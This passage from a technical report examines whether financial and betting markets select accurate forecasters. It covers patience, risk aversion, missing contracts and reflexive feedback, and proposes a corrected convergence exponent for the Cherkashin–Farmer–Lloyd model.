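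Traders can also tie for the highest index when some are more accurate and others more patient. Blume and Easley show that with four or more possible outcomes, a trader with correct beliefs can tie and still vanish, if the patient traders' beliefs surround the true probabilities. The correct trader holds much of the wealth only when past outcomes have occurred in almost exactly their true proportions. With four outcomes, the deviations from those proportions form a random walk in three dimensions, which eventually moves away from its starting point and stays away. An exact tie would be a coincidence, but with one, prices may come close to the truth only a finite number of times.

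### A growing economy

The argument that risk aversion doesn't matter used the bound on total consumption. Without it, the winner's marginal utility can fall towards zero, and the shape of the utility function starts to count. Blume and Easley work out the case of steady growth at a rate g. If trader i has a constant relative risk aversion γ_i, the index becomes

k_i = ln β_i − D(q||s_i) − γ_i g,

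apart from a term that is the same for everyone. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines the same ingredients (accuracy, patience and risk aversion) in a model where some investors are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. Yan's index has the opposite sign, so an investor survives if and only if theirs is the lowest.

Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a round and Bob and Cleo are equally patient, but Bob has a relative risk aversion of 1 and Cleo of 3. Growth lowers his index by 0.02 and hers by 0.06. The gap of 0.04 is about twice the reduction from his bad forecast, so Bob ends up with the wealth. This happens slowly, with Cleo's share halving only about every 106 rounds even when Bob has most of the money.

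Cleo loses because she expects to be richer later and would value extra consumption much less then, so she consumes more now. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy with no uncertainty. The outcome depends on how willing a trader is to postpone consumption, and "risk aversion" is a misleading name for that here. In a shrinking economy the advantage is reversed.

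According to Yan, even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate the market. This is a more serious problem for the selection argument than the Bob and Cleo example, because nobody expects real investors to have identical preferences.

### Missing contracts

An informed trader can profit from someone else's mistake only if a suitable contract exists. Blume and Easley construct an economy with a single asset, which two traders buy from a third. One buyer knows that money invested in the asset doubles each round, while the other, an optimist, is sure that it triples. Each can act on this disagreement only by buying more or less of the asset.

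With the utility function in the example (a relative risk aversion of one half), people save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate buyer saves a quarter of their wealth each round, and the optimist saves three-eighths. The asset pays both the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's grows by half every round. Ten rounds after they were equally rich, the accurate buyer has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth.

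Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and its result depends on that utility function. If relative risk aversion were above one, traders would save less when they expected a higher return, and a pessimist would outlast the accurate buyer instead. In both cases, saving determines who survives because the traders can't bet on what they disagree about. In a fuller version of the example, where neither trader is completely certain, adding the missing contract lets the accurate trader bet against the optimist, who then vanishes.

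The failure occurs in more than one example. Blume and Easley cite work by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay on markets with only money and one risky asset. In those markets, a patient trader with correct beliefs can be driven out, and beliefs don't determine which traders are driven out.

Blume and Easley reject a different argument for the survival of mistaken traders, made by De Long and colleagues in 1991. In that argument, each overconfident trader will probably do badly, but a lucky few will do so well that the group as a whole prospers. Suppose each trader bets on their own coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a correct bet pays double. Accurate traders put 60 per cent of their money on heads and the rest on tails, while overconfident traders put 90 per cent on heads and the rest on tails. Before spending, average wealth grows by 4 per cent a round in the accurate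 group and by 16 per cent in the overconfident one, yet a typical overconfident trader loses about a quarter of their wealth each round. The high average depends on traders whose coins land heads about 93 per cent of the time. After 50 rounds, fewer than one trader in a million has been that lucky. In any finite group, the overconfident traders' combined share of wealth therefore eventually goes to zero.

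### Moving prices without money

Mistaken traders in Kogan and colleagues' stock market can lose nearly all their wealth and still affect the price. A small version of this effect occurs in the pool. Suppose a bettor who gives Yes a chance of 0.1 holds a hundred-thousandth of the money, and everyone else knows the coin is fair. This bettor moves the price of the next toss by only 0.000004, but has a much larger proportional effect on the price of a contract that pays only if the next 20 tosses are all No. The informed bettors put the chance of that at about one in a million, and the mistaken bettor puts it at 12 per cent. The contract's price is again the wealth-weighted average, which is 2.2 in a million, more than double what it would be without the mistaken bettor.

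Such a contract would hardly matter in a betting pool, but it resembles the unlikely disasters that lower the share price in Kogan and colleagues' model. In the model, two groups of traders start with equal wealth and trade a share that pays a single dividend against a bond that pays one unit for certain on the same day. If everyone has logarithmic utility, the formula for the share price means that the price of a bond, measured in shares, is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' expectations of one divided by the dividend.

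In the pool, each trader's contribution to this kind of average was a probability, so it could never exceed one. Here the contribution depends on one divided by the dividend, which has no upper limit and becomes enormous if the dividend collapses. A trader who overestimates the chance of a collapse can therefore count for more in the average than a much wealthier trader.

In the paper's numerical case, the dividend is 400 years away and its expected growth is 12 per cent a year, but the pessimists believe that it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. In a typical run, their share of the wealth falls below 1 per cent after 18 years and to about five trillionths after a century. But with 300 years left, their expected value for one divided by the dividend is about 8 × 10^16 times the correct one. The product of these two figures is about 400,000, so the pessimists still set the price, which is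 lower by about that factor than it would be without them. Their influence lasts for about a third of the 400 years.

The accurate traders have nearly all the wealth, but they don't push the price back up because they limit how much protection against a collapse they sell to the pessimists. They profit from these sales on average, but after a collapse they would have very little left, just when each unit of consumption was worth most to them. The pessimists would then own most of what remained, so their beliefs determine today's price of consumption in a collapse.

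Traders can also keep their wealth without influencing the price. Blume and Easley describe a result by Scott Condie about traders who consider a set of probabilities and judge each investment by whichever is worst for it. If total resources are constant and the set includes the true probabilities, these traders may refuse to bet, so they keep their wealth while those who do bet set the price. If total resources are uncertain and the true probabilities are well inside the set, they vanish when they trade with people who have correct beliefs.

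### What defenders of the selection argument can reply

Differences in saving undermine the claim that better forecasters accumulate the wealth, but patience protects a bad forecaster only if nobody is both accurate and nearly as patient. When Bob saves 98 per cent and holds the price at 0.4, any newcomer who knows the coin is fair and saves more than about 96 per cent will eventually overtake him. Accurate traders have less of an advantage when accuracy costs money. Blume and Easley cite a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed ones don't vanish.

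Missing contracts undermine the same claim, because a better forecaster can't gain wealth from a bet that the market doesn't offer. The reply is that disagreement gives somebody a reason to create the contract. That seems plausible for share prices or elections, but less so for something like a person's future wages.

Kogan and colleagues show that traders can lose their wealth without losing their influence on prices, so the price can be wrong even after the traders with accurate beliefs have the money. The effect is largest for distant payoffs and large errors. If the pessimists in the same 400-year market underestimated growth by only about 3 percentage points, their influence would typically end after about 270 years, when they still had more than 1 per cent of the wealth. Blume and Easley also show that when total resources are constant, a trader who consumes nearly all of them does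 set the prices of contracts on the next round.

Mistaken investors can take a very long time to lose their wealth, even when every condition of the theorem holds. Yan finds that when investors have identical preferences, mistaken ones can't survive in the limit, but that the process is "excessively slow" in calibrated versions of the model. In the logarithmic case of Kogan and colleagues' model, an investor whose estimate of annual growth is off by e falls behind an accurate investor at an average rate of e²/(2σ²) a year, where σ is the volatility of the dividend. With their volatility of 18 per cent and an error of 2 percentage points, the accurate investor takes about 740 years to become 99 times as rich as the mistaken one. After a century, the mistaken investor is richer in 29 per cent of runs.

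Defenders answer that investors can be wrong about many assets at once, which speeds up selection. *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* (Fedyk and Walden, 2007) finds that the time selection takes is often inversely proportional to the number of stocks, so a process that takes 500 years with one stock takes about a year with 500. Relative entropies add up over independent events, so a trader who is slightly wrong about each of 500 coins loses 500 times as fast as one who is slightly wrong about a single coin. When the model is calibrated to US stocks, selection takes about fifty years. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent (2 percentage points on a return of 10 per cent) loses almost 95 per cent of their wealth in about 25 years.

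These faster estimates apply to people who make separate mistakes about many assets. Someone who is wrong only about the growth of the whole economy is in effect making one bad bet, so the estimate of several centuries still applies to them. Even 25 to 50 years is most of an investing lifetime, and during that time new investors enter the market with their own money and mistaken beliefs.

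## When the bets change the outcome

In every market discussed so far, bets did not affect the true probability. Cherkashin and colleagues drop that assumption to cover cases like the dishonest jockey and the company that succeeds because people invest in it. They note that the financier George Soros stressed this feedback in financial markets and called it "market reflexivity".

The paper describes the feedback with a reality map, q(p), which gives the true probability of Yes when a share p of the money is on Yes. If 60 per cent of the money is on a horse with a dishonest jockey, the horse's true chance of winning might be 40 per cent, so q(0.6) would be 0.4. As before, bettors have fixed beliefs and stake the full Kelly amount.

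To vary the strength of the feedback, the paper uses the family of maps

q(p) = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan( πα(p − 1/2) / (4p(1−p)) ).

The number α is the slope of the map at a price of 0.5. When α is zero, the coin is always fair. The larger α is, the more a small lead in the betting affects the outcome. The table compares these maps with two simpler ones.

| Game | Map | q at a price of 0.6 | Where the price goes |
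|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Self-defeating | q = 1 − p | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Weakly self-reinforcing | α = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Purely subjective | q = p | 0.60 | The winner's belief |
| Strongly self-reinforcing | α = 1.5 | 0.65 | Close to 0 or 1 |

In the simulations, 29 bettors start with equal money and hold the beliefs 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 29/30. In the self-defeating game, q at first varies between about 0.3 and 0.7. A Yes enriches the bettors who favour Yes, which makes another Yes less likely, so wealth moves back and forth until the bettor who believes 0.5 collects it. With weak reinforcement, q wanders further and stays high or low for longer. It is still noticeably spread out after 2,000 rounds but eventually reaches 0.5. In the purely subjective game, q swings widely and then settles at one of the 29 beliefs, which differs from run to run. With strong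 reinforcement, q starts near 0.5 but soon moves towards 0 or 1, and the first few tosses largely determine which.

### Which prices attract

Settlement still follows Bayes' rule in every round, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what produces the outcomes. The log-loss bound also still holds, since it covers every possible sequence of outcomes. But in the earlier sections, wealth went to the bettor whose belief was closest to the truth from the start. Here, whether the 0.8 bettor is right depends on the price, which depends on who has the money, which depends on past outcomes. No belief is correct in advance, so we can no longer use the match with Bayes' rule to predict who will win or whether the price will be right.

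We can instead work out where the price tends to go. Let V again be the wealth-weighted variance of the bettors' beliefs. With full stakes, a Yes raises the price by V/p and a No lowers it by V/(1−p). Since Yes has probability q, the expected change is

qV/p − (1−q)V/(1−p) = (q − p) × V/(p(1−p)).

V is positive as long as people with different beliefs have money. The price therefore tends to rise when q(p) is above p and to fall when q(p) is below p. At a fixed point, where q(p) = p, it has no tendency to move. Close to a fixed point p*, the map is nearly a straight line with slope μ, so

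q − p ≈ (μ − 1)(p − p*).

The price tends to move back towards p* if μ is below one and away from it if μ is above one. At a price of 0.5, the slope is −1 for the self-defeating map, 0.5 for the weakly reinforcing one and 1.5 for the strongly reinforcing one, which fits the simulations.

A tendency on average does not prove that the price converges, but there is a proof for the market in which every belief between 0 and 1 starts with equal money. After m Yeses in t rounds, the price in that market is (m+1)/(t+2). This is also the fraction of white balls in an urn that starts with one white ball and one black ball and gains a white ball after each Yes and a black ball after each No. In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth studied urns of this kind, letting the chance of adding a white ball be any function of the current fraction of white balls. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025)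 reviews later results on them.

Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, proves three results that carry over to the market:

- If the map is continuous, the price converges to a fixed point with probability one.
- It never converges to a fixed point between 0 and 1 that repels it on both sides.
- It has a positive chance of converging to any fixed point that attracts it from both sides, provided that it can get near that point.

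For smooth maps, *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) combines these into one statement, that the price converges to a fixed point where the map's slope is at most one.

The condition applies to every fixed point, including those at 0 and 1. In the α family, the slope at 0 and 1 is 8/(π²α). When α is 0.9, the slope is about 0.90, so 0 and 1 attract the price as well as 0.5. Six Noes in a row at the start would take the price to 0.125, and a price below about 0.13 tends to fall towards 0. The price 0.5 stops being the only attractor once α exceeds about 0.81. *A simple evolutionary game with feedback between perception and reality* (Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd, 2007), an earlier version of the work, treats it as the only attractor whenever α is below one.

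### The purely subjective game

When q equals p, every price is a fixed point with a slope of exactly one. A Yes has probability p and pays 1/p per unit staked, and a No has probability 1−p and pays 1/(1−p). A bettor with wealth share w and belief s therefore has an expected share after the round of

p × ws/p + (1−p) × w(1−s)/(1−p) = ws + w(1−s) = w.

The game is fair to every bettor, whatever they believe, because the expected value of each bettor's share of the money never changes. If no two bettors have the same belief, one of them eventually takes all the money, so each share ends at either one or zero. The chance that a bettor's share ends at one must therefore equal the share they started with. Someone who starts with a tenth of the money has a one in ten chance of ending up with all of it, whether their belief is 0.5 or 0.99.

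To see why one bettor takes everything, consider the paper's formula for the probability of m Yeses in t rounds:

P(m) = w_1 B(m; t, s_1) + … + w_N B(m; t, s_N).

Here B(m; t, s) is the binomial probability of m Yeses in t tosses of a coin whose chance of Yes is s, and the w's are the opening wealth shares. We would get the same probabilities by drawing one bettor at the start, with chances equal to their wealth shares, and then using that bettor's probability of Yes for every toss. With a fixed coin, the bettor who is right about it ends up with all the money. Nobody makes such a draw in the purely subjective game, but we couldn't tell the two games apart from a record of their outcomes and prices.

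On a fair coin, Ann (0.8) was almost certain to lose her money to Bob (0.4). In the purely subjective game, they start with equal wealth and each has an even chance of taking everything. The winner typically has 99 times as much as the loser after 12 to 14 rounds. Cherkashin and colleagues' 29 bettors need much longer because their beliefs are closer together. After 1,000 rounds a different bettor could still quite easily take the lead, but after 100,000 rounds one of them has almost all the wealth. A leader with 99 per cent of the money still has a one in a hundred chance of losing it all.

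Each bettor's expected wealth is constant, but their typical wealth falls. A bettor's expected log gain is D(q||p) − D(q||s). When q equals p, the first term is zero, leaving a loss of D(p||s) that only someone who bets exactly the market price avoids. At a price of 0.6, Ann's expected log wealth falls by 0.105 a round and Bob's by 0.081.

As we saw earlier, Cleo has nothing to gain in any round. In their 2007 simulations, Cherkashin and colleagues found that the inefficiency was "essentially zero at all times", and remarked that any set of bettors seems to make this market efficient automatically. This market converges in all four senses from the start of the report, but luck decides who wins. The winner also appears to have been an excellent forecaster, because the long-run proportion of Yeses matches their belief.

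### The Pólya urn

With equal money on every belief, the purely subjective game is the same as the Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats for ever. The fraction of red balls settles with probability one, but its limit is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Economists call this result "lock-in".

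The usual proof resembles the argument about drawing a bettor. The probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, not on their order. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the draws behave like tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random before the first toss.

The limit is random only because the slope is exactly one. Bernard Friedman devised another urn, in which each draw adds balls of both colours. Pemantle points out that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the fraction still goes to one half. The reality map for that urn has a slope of 999/1,001, or about 0.998. A market with feedback this strong would also return to 0.5 eventually, but so slowly that early luck would in practice decide the price (the next section gives the rates).

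### Lock-in by early luck

When the map's slope at 0.5 is above one, the price can settle at only a few values, and the opening tosses largely determine which one. Cherkashin and colleagues give an extreme case in which Yes is certain if more than half the money is on it and impossible if less than half is, so the first toss determines all the others.

Lock-in can also happen at a price between 0 and 1. Franchini describes a model by Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski in which each new customer asks three earlier customers, chosen at random, which of two products they bought. The customer follows the majority with probability a and otherwise buys the other product. If a is below 5/6, the two products end up with equal shares of the market. If a is 7/8, equal shares are unstable, and one product ends up with 79 per cent of the market and the other with 21, with chance deciding which gets the larger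 share. Suppose a betting market has money on every belief, and the probability of the outcome depends on the price in the same way that a new customer's choice depends on market share. The price would settle at 0.21 or 0.79, and the market would be efficient at either price.

Whether feedback is strong enough for lock-in has to be measured case by case. Franchini reviews experiments by van de Rijt in which people chose between two answers to a question. In one version, they saw how many earlier participants had actually chosen each answer. In another, one answer had an artificial lead, averaging about 110 to 10. In terms of the reality map, the proportion who chose an answer, q(p), rose with its current popularity, p, but stayed below it, so an answer could attract more people as it became more popular and still lose its lead.

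Gelastopoulos and colleagues distinguish this gradual influence from the extra boost an option gets from being ahead, even narrowly. In their model, an unappealing option can keep a majority permanently if the boost is large enough that more than half of people choose it as soon as it takes the lead. These experiments measured the effect of popularity rather than of money staked, but they show that positive feedback alone need not produce lock-in.

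### A bettor rich enough to move the odds

Cleo has too little money to affect the price, but a rich bettor who knows the reality map can change the outcome with her own bets. Suppose she has a share w of the wealth, and her only opponent has the rest and always believes the probability of Yes is 0.5. If she puts 0.5 + x of her money on Yes, the price becomes 0.5 + wx and the true probability becomes about 0.5 + μwx.

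Her expected log gain is D(q||p) − D(q||s), where s is now the proportion she puts on Yes. She profits if q is closer to her own bet than to the price. Near 0.5, relative entropy grows with the square of the distance, so q has to be more than halfway from the price to her bet:

μw > (w + 1)/2, or w > 1/(2μ − 1).

When the slope is 2, she needs more than a third of the wealth. At 1.5 she needs more than half, and at 1 or less no share is enough. Cherkashin and colleagues get the same condition from the second derivative of her expected log gain. Below the threshold, her best bet is 0.5, and she only breaks even.

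Above the threshold, her growth rate can rise as she gets richer, which Cherkashin and colleagues call increasing returns. For the map with an α of 2, a bettor with half the wealth does best by putting about 79 per cent of her money on one outcome, no matter which. Her log wealth then grows by about 0.020 a round. With 70 per cent of the wealth, it can grow by about 0.035. As she gets richer still, the rate must fall because her opponent has less left to lose, and at 90 per cent it is back to about 0.020.

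An informed bettor usually makes a market more efficient, but here the rich bettor's knowledge makes an efficient market inefficient, and she profits from the resulting gap between the price and the true probability. Before she bets, both are 0.5, and Cleo has nothing to gain. If the rich bettor has half the market's wealth and puts 79 per cent of her share on Yes, the price rises to about 0.645 and the true probability to about 0.75. Cleo could then earn about 0.025 a round.

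The calculation covers only the next round. A rich bettor's stakes also affect later wealth and therefore later probabilities, so the best bet for that round may not be the best in the long run. An informed bettor who starts poor doesn't have this problem, because her early bets change almost nothing. Cherkashin and colleagues argue that by the time she has most of the money, the price is already close to a fixed point that attracts it, so she has little effect on how the market gets there.

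### Does the game always end efficient?

Cherkashin and colleagues write that they "always find" that wealth ends up concentrated on a single point, and that the market is then perfectly efficient. But the market is perfectly efficient only if the price at that point equals the true probability.

The market can fail to become efficient if no bettor holds the right belief. In the game with 29 bettors and an α of 1.5, the price cannot rise above the highest belief, 29/30. If it reaches that limit, the true probability is 0.981, and Cleo earns 0.004 a round forever.

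With fewer beliefs, wealth may not concentrate. In the self-defeating game with only the 0.3 and 0.8 bettors, the true probability is about 0.2 when the 0.8 bettor has nearly all the wealth, so the 0.3 bettor gains. When the 0.3 bettor has nearly all of it, the true probability is about 0.7, so the 0.8 bettor gains. Neither can win permanently, and the price keeps fluctuating. For neither to gain on the other in the long run, the true probability must average 0.561, the level at which the two beliefs are equally good, so the price averages 0.439. Because relative entropy is convex, Cleo's average growth rate is at least 0.03 a round, which is what she would earn if the price and the true probability stayed at these averages.

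A more serious exception is one of the paper's own maps, q(p) = 3p mod 1, where q is the fractional part of three times the price. As the price goes from 0 to 1/3, q rises from 0 to 1, then drops to 0 and starts rising again. It drops to 0 again at 2/3. The slope is 3 at every fixed point, so they all repel the price, which goes to one of the two jumps instead.

When the price is just below 1/3, the true probability q is close to 1, so the next toss is almost certainly Yes and the price rises. When the price is just above 1/3, q is close to 0, so the next toss is almost certainly No and the price falls. Wealth concentrates on beliefs near 1/3 and the price settles there, even though q is almost never near 1/3.

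Cherkashin and colleagues report that q switches between high and low with a period of a few hundred rounds, but the update rule implies a much faster cycle. With money on every belief, a Yes in round 1,000 raises the price by about 0.0007 and a No lowers it by about half as much. One Yes is enough to take the price above 1/3, and one or two Noes bring it back, so the outcomes mostly repeat the pattern Yes, No, No. The pattern is nearly the same with 29 bettors. Once the bettor who believes exactly 1/3 has most of the money, whether the price is above or below 1/3 depends mainly on which neighbouring bettor is richer. A Yes multiplies the ratio of the upper neighbour's wealth to the lower one's by 1.22, and a No multiplies it by 0.90, so two Noes almost cancel a Yes.

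A small bettor who knows the map can predict nearly every toss. When Yes is almost certain, she stakes nearly everything on it at a price of 1/3 and triples her money, a log gain of about 1.10. When No is almost certain, she bets on No at a price of 2/3 and her money grows by half, a log gain of about 0.41. Over a cycle of three rounds, one Yes and two No, her wealth multiplies by 6.75.

So wealth concentrates and the price settles, but the price isn't the true probability and the profits never disappear. Comparing the price with how often Yes occurs overall would not reveal the problem, since Yes occurs in about a third of the rounds. The log-loss bound doesn't rule this out either, because no bettor with a fixed belief can do much better over the whole sequence than a constant forecast of 1/3.

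The paper's measurements of inefficiency do not include this map, and the convergence theorem for urns does not cover it because the map isn't continuous. In 2007, Cherkashin and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal proof of how it behaves. They suggested treating each jump as a vertical line, so that the point where it crosses the diagonal acts like a stable fixed point. This correctly predicts where the price goes, but q never actually takes the values between the two ends of a jump.

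If the drop were very steep instead of vertical, the market would eventually become efficient, because the map would have a true fixed point on the steep part, with a large negative slope, and the price would converge to it. But the price could converge only once its steps were much smaller than the width of the drop. If q fell from 1 to 0 over a price range of 0.001, reaching steps that small would take many thousands of rounds. A real market could have a feedback rule like this if, for example, an authority stepped in to prevent a bank from failing whenever the market priced that failure above one third.

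## How fast a market with feedback becomes efficient

A price can converge to a fixed point extremely slowly. With money on every belief and no feedback, the growth rate of Cleo, the tiny bettor who knows the true probability, falls as 1/(2t). Cherkashin and colleagues found that self-reinforcing feedback slows this decline, and derived a formula for how much. One step of their derivation contains an error, and correcting it changes the exponent for most self-reinforcing games. Our correction, below, has not been published, so we show every step and then compare the result with known theorems about urns.

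### The pull towards a fixed point

With equal money on every belief, the price p after m Yeses in t rounds is again (m+1)/(t+2). Another Yes raises the price by (1−p)/(t+3), and a No lowers it by p/(t+3). The steps therefore shrink like 1/t, and the expected step is (q−p)/(t+3), where q is the probability of a Yes.

Let y be the distance from the price to a fixed point p* where the reality map has slope μ. Near p*, q − p is about (μ−1)y, so each round multiplies the average distance by about 1 − (1−μ)/t. Multiplying these factors together over many rounds gives

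average distance ∝ t^(μ−1).

Franchini gives the same exponent for urns whose map is a straight line. Halving the average distance takes twice as many rounds if there is no feedback, four times as many if the slope is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.9. In the self-defeating game, where the slope is −1, it takes 41 per cent more rounds. In the Friedman urn that adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the slope is about 0.998 and halving the distance takes about 10^150 times as many rounds.

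Cleo doesn't profit from the distance itself. She profits from the gap between q and p, which is only 1−μ times as large. Near a fixed point between 0 and 1, her growth rate is therefore

inefficiency ≈ (1−μ)² y² / (2p*(1−p*)).

Suppose the fixed point is 0.5 and the price is 0.6. Without feedback, q is 0.5 and she earns 0.020 a round. With a slope of 0.9, q is 0.59 and she earns 0.0002. Strong feedback means she earns much less per round when the price is a given distance from the fixed point, but the price also takes much longer to close that distance.

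### Adding up the luck

The average distance doesn't measure the average inefficiency, because runs with the price above p* cancel runs with the price below it. Cleo profits in both cases, so we need the average of y². Most of that average comes from luck, which we can add up round by round.

1. In round k, luck moves the price up or down by an amount of order 1/k.
2. By round t, the pull has shrunk that movement by a factor of (k/t)^(1−μ).
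3. What remains of it is t^(μ−1) × (±k^(−μ)). The total effect of luck is therefore t^(μ−1) times the sum of 1, 2^(−μ), 3^(−μ) and so on up to t^(−μ), each with a random sign.

Cherkashin and colleagues follow the same steps and then put the typical size of this sum at t^((1−μ)/2), which makes the typical distance t^((μ−1)/2). They conclude that inefficiency falls as t^(−g), where g is 1 for flat or self-defeating maps and 1−μ for self-reinforcing maps with a fixed point between 0 and 1. For fixed points at 0 and 1, where inefficiency is proportional to the distance rather than its square, they give g as (1−μ)/2.

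The error is in the size of the sum. When terms have independent random signs, the square of the sum is on average equal to the sum of the squares, which here is

1 + 2^(−2μ) + 3^(−2μ) + … + t^(−2μ).

If the slope μ is below 1/2, the sum of the squares grows as t^(1−2μ)/(1−2μ), so the typical size of the original sum is of order t^(1/2−μ). If μ is exactly 1/2, the squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is about ln t. If μ is above 1/2, their sum stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. The formula in the 2009 paper is right when μ is 0 or 1 but too large in between. When μ is 1/2 and there are a million terms, it gives a typical size of 32 instead of the correct 3.8.

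Multiplying by t^(μ−1) and squaring gives the corrected speeds for a fixed point between 0 and 1:

- Below a slope of 1/2, inefficiency falls as 1/t, so g is 1.
- At exactly 1/2, it falls as (ln t)/t.
- Above 1/2, it falls as t^(−2(1−μ)), so g is 2(1−μ), twice the value in the paper.

Moderate feedback therefore leaves the exponent unchanged and alters only the constant in front. To find the constant, note that luck in round k has a variance of about p*(1−p*)/k². The average of y² is then p*(1−p*)/((1−2μ)t), and putting this into the formula for inefficiency gives

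(1−μ)² / (2(1−2μ)t).

This is lowest, at the familiar 1/(2t), when μ is zero. It is 12.5 per cent higher at a slope of 0.25, 80 per cent higher at 0.4, and a third higher in the self-defeating game. Self-defeating feedback corrects the price faster, but it pushes the true probability to the other side of the fixed point, so any remaining distance between the price and the fixed point is more profitable.

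### An exact check

For a straight-line map through the centre, q = 1/2 + μ(p − 1/2), we can check these exponents without approximation. Let n be t + 2, and let L be n(2p−1), which is the number of Yeses so far minus the number of Noes. Each round changes L by +1 or −1, with an average change of μL/n. The expected value of L² after the round is therefore L² + 2μL²/n + 1. Writing V(n) for the average of (2p−1)² over all possible runs, we get

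V(n+1) = [(n² + 2μn) V(n) + 1] / (n+1)²,

starting from V(2) = 0, because the opening price is 0.5. When the price is near 0.5, inefficiency is about (1−μ)²V/2, so the two shrink at the same rate. The last two columns of the table give the exponent at which V falls between two values of n.

| Slope | g in the 2009 formula | Corrected g | Exact, n from 100 to 10,000 | Exact, n from 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
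|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1, with a logarithm | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

At a slope of 0.5, the logarithm keeps the measured exponent well below 1 for a long time. Between n = 10 and n = 100 the exponent is only 0.59, so someone with short runs could easily mistake it for the paper's 0.50.

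### The elephant and the urn

Probabilists know the straight-line case as the elephant random walk, which Schütz and Trimper introduced in 2004. At each step the walker picks one of its past steps at random, then repeats it with probability r and otherwise does the opposite. The walker's position corresponds to L, and r corresponds to a slope of μ = 2r − 1. *Elephant Random Walks and their connection to Pólya-type urns* (Baur and Bertoin, 2016) quotes Schütz and Trimper's formulas for the average squared position, which grows as n/(1−2μ) when μ < 1/2, as n ln n when μ = 1/2, and as n^(2μ) when μ > 1/2. Dividing by n² gives the corrected exponents.

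Baur and Bertoin also show that the walker's first steps influence its long-run behaviour only when the slope is above 1/2. The recursion shows how strong this influence is in the market. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and somebody moves the price back to 0.5 after ten rounds, leaving the later steps the same size as before. This reduces the average squared distance much later by 70 per cent. Without feedback, the same intervention reduces the average squared distance after 10,000 rounds by only 0.1 per cent.

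Most reality maps are curved, but the eventual speed of convergence depends only on the slope μ at the fixed point. Renlund (2018), in *Limit theorems for stochastic approximation algorithms*, proves this for a broad class of processes with steps of order 1/n. In the market, the theorems apply when the price converges to an attracting fixed point between 0 and 1 where the map is smooth. If μ is below 1/2, the gap between the price and the fixed point, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. If μ is 1/2, the multiplier is √(n/ln n) instead. If μ is above 1/2, the multiplier is n^(1−μ), and the product converges to a random number that can depend on how the process started. Unless that number is zero, the price eventually stays on one side of the fixed point, and Cleo can keep betting in the same direction.

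Renlund finds that the change in behaviour occurs in Friedman's urn when each draw adds three times as many balls of the drawn colour as of the other. The slope of the corresponding map is then 1/2.

Lasmar, Mailler and Selmi (2018), in *Multiple drawing multi-colour urns by stochastic approximation*, find the same three cases for urns from which several balls are drawn at once. Such urns can have several attracting fixed points, and the theorem applies to whichever one a run approaches. For slopes below 1/2, their variance translates to p*(1−p*)/(1−2μ) in the market, which matches the calculation above. Neri and Pinto (2026), in *Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns*, use a lemma that gives a bound for every n instead of only a limit. Applied to the average squared distance here, it gives a bound of order 1/n if 2(1−μ) is greater than one, which again means a slope below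 1/2.

No erratum to the 2009 paper seems to have appeared.

### Prices that go to 0 or 1

The calculation above greatly overstates the effect of luck when the price is approaching 0 or 1, because it assumes that luck moves the price by an amount of order 1/k in every round. Near 0, for example, where the map is roughly q = μp, almost every outcome is a No, which lowers the price very slightly, and an occasional Yes raises it by about 1/t.

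We can count the Yeses instead. Let K be the number of Yeses plus one, so that the price is K/n.

1. The chance that the next outcome is a Yes is μK/n.
2. The expected value of K therefore grows by a factor of 1 + μ/n each round, so K grows in proportion to n^μ.
3. The price, K/n, shrinks in proportion to n^(μ−1).
4. Cherkashin and colleagues show that inefficiency near 0 is about (1 − μ + μ ln μ)p. It is proportional to the price, so it also shrinks as n^(μ−1).

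The exponent g is therefore 1−μ, again twice the paper's value. For example, if the slope at 0 is 0.54, ten times as many rounds bring 3.5 times as many Yeses, and the price and Cleo's growth rate both fall to about 35 per cent of their earlier values.

This case also corresponds to an elephant random walk. In the model that Miyazaki and Takei studied in *Limit theorems for the 'laziest' minimal random walk model of elephant type* (2020), the walker can only move forward or rest. If a randomly recalled past step was forward, the walker repeats it with a fixed probability, which corresponds to μ. Otherwise it rests. According to *Phase transitions for a unidirectional elephant random walk* (2024), they proved that the number of forward steps in the first n steps, divided by n^μ, approaches a random number with a Mittag-Leffler distribution. Chance therefore affects the number of Yeses, but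 not the exponent at which it grows.

### The simulations fit the wrong formula better

Cherkashin and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of 3,000 bettors, averaged over many runs. They took the simulated exponents from a 2005 technical report by M. Miller. The maps labelled by α are the arctangent family from the previous section.

| Reality map | Where the price goes | Slope there | Simulated g | 2009 formula | Corrected, single run | Corrected, average over runs |
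|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| α = 1.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
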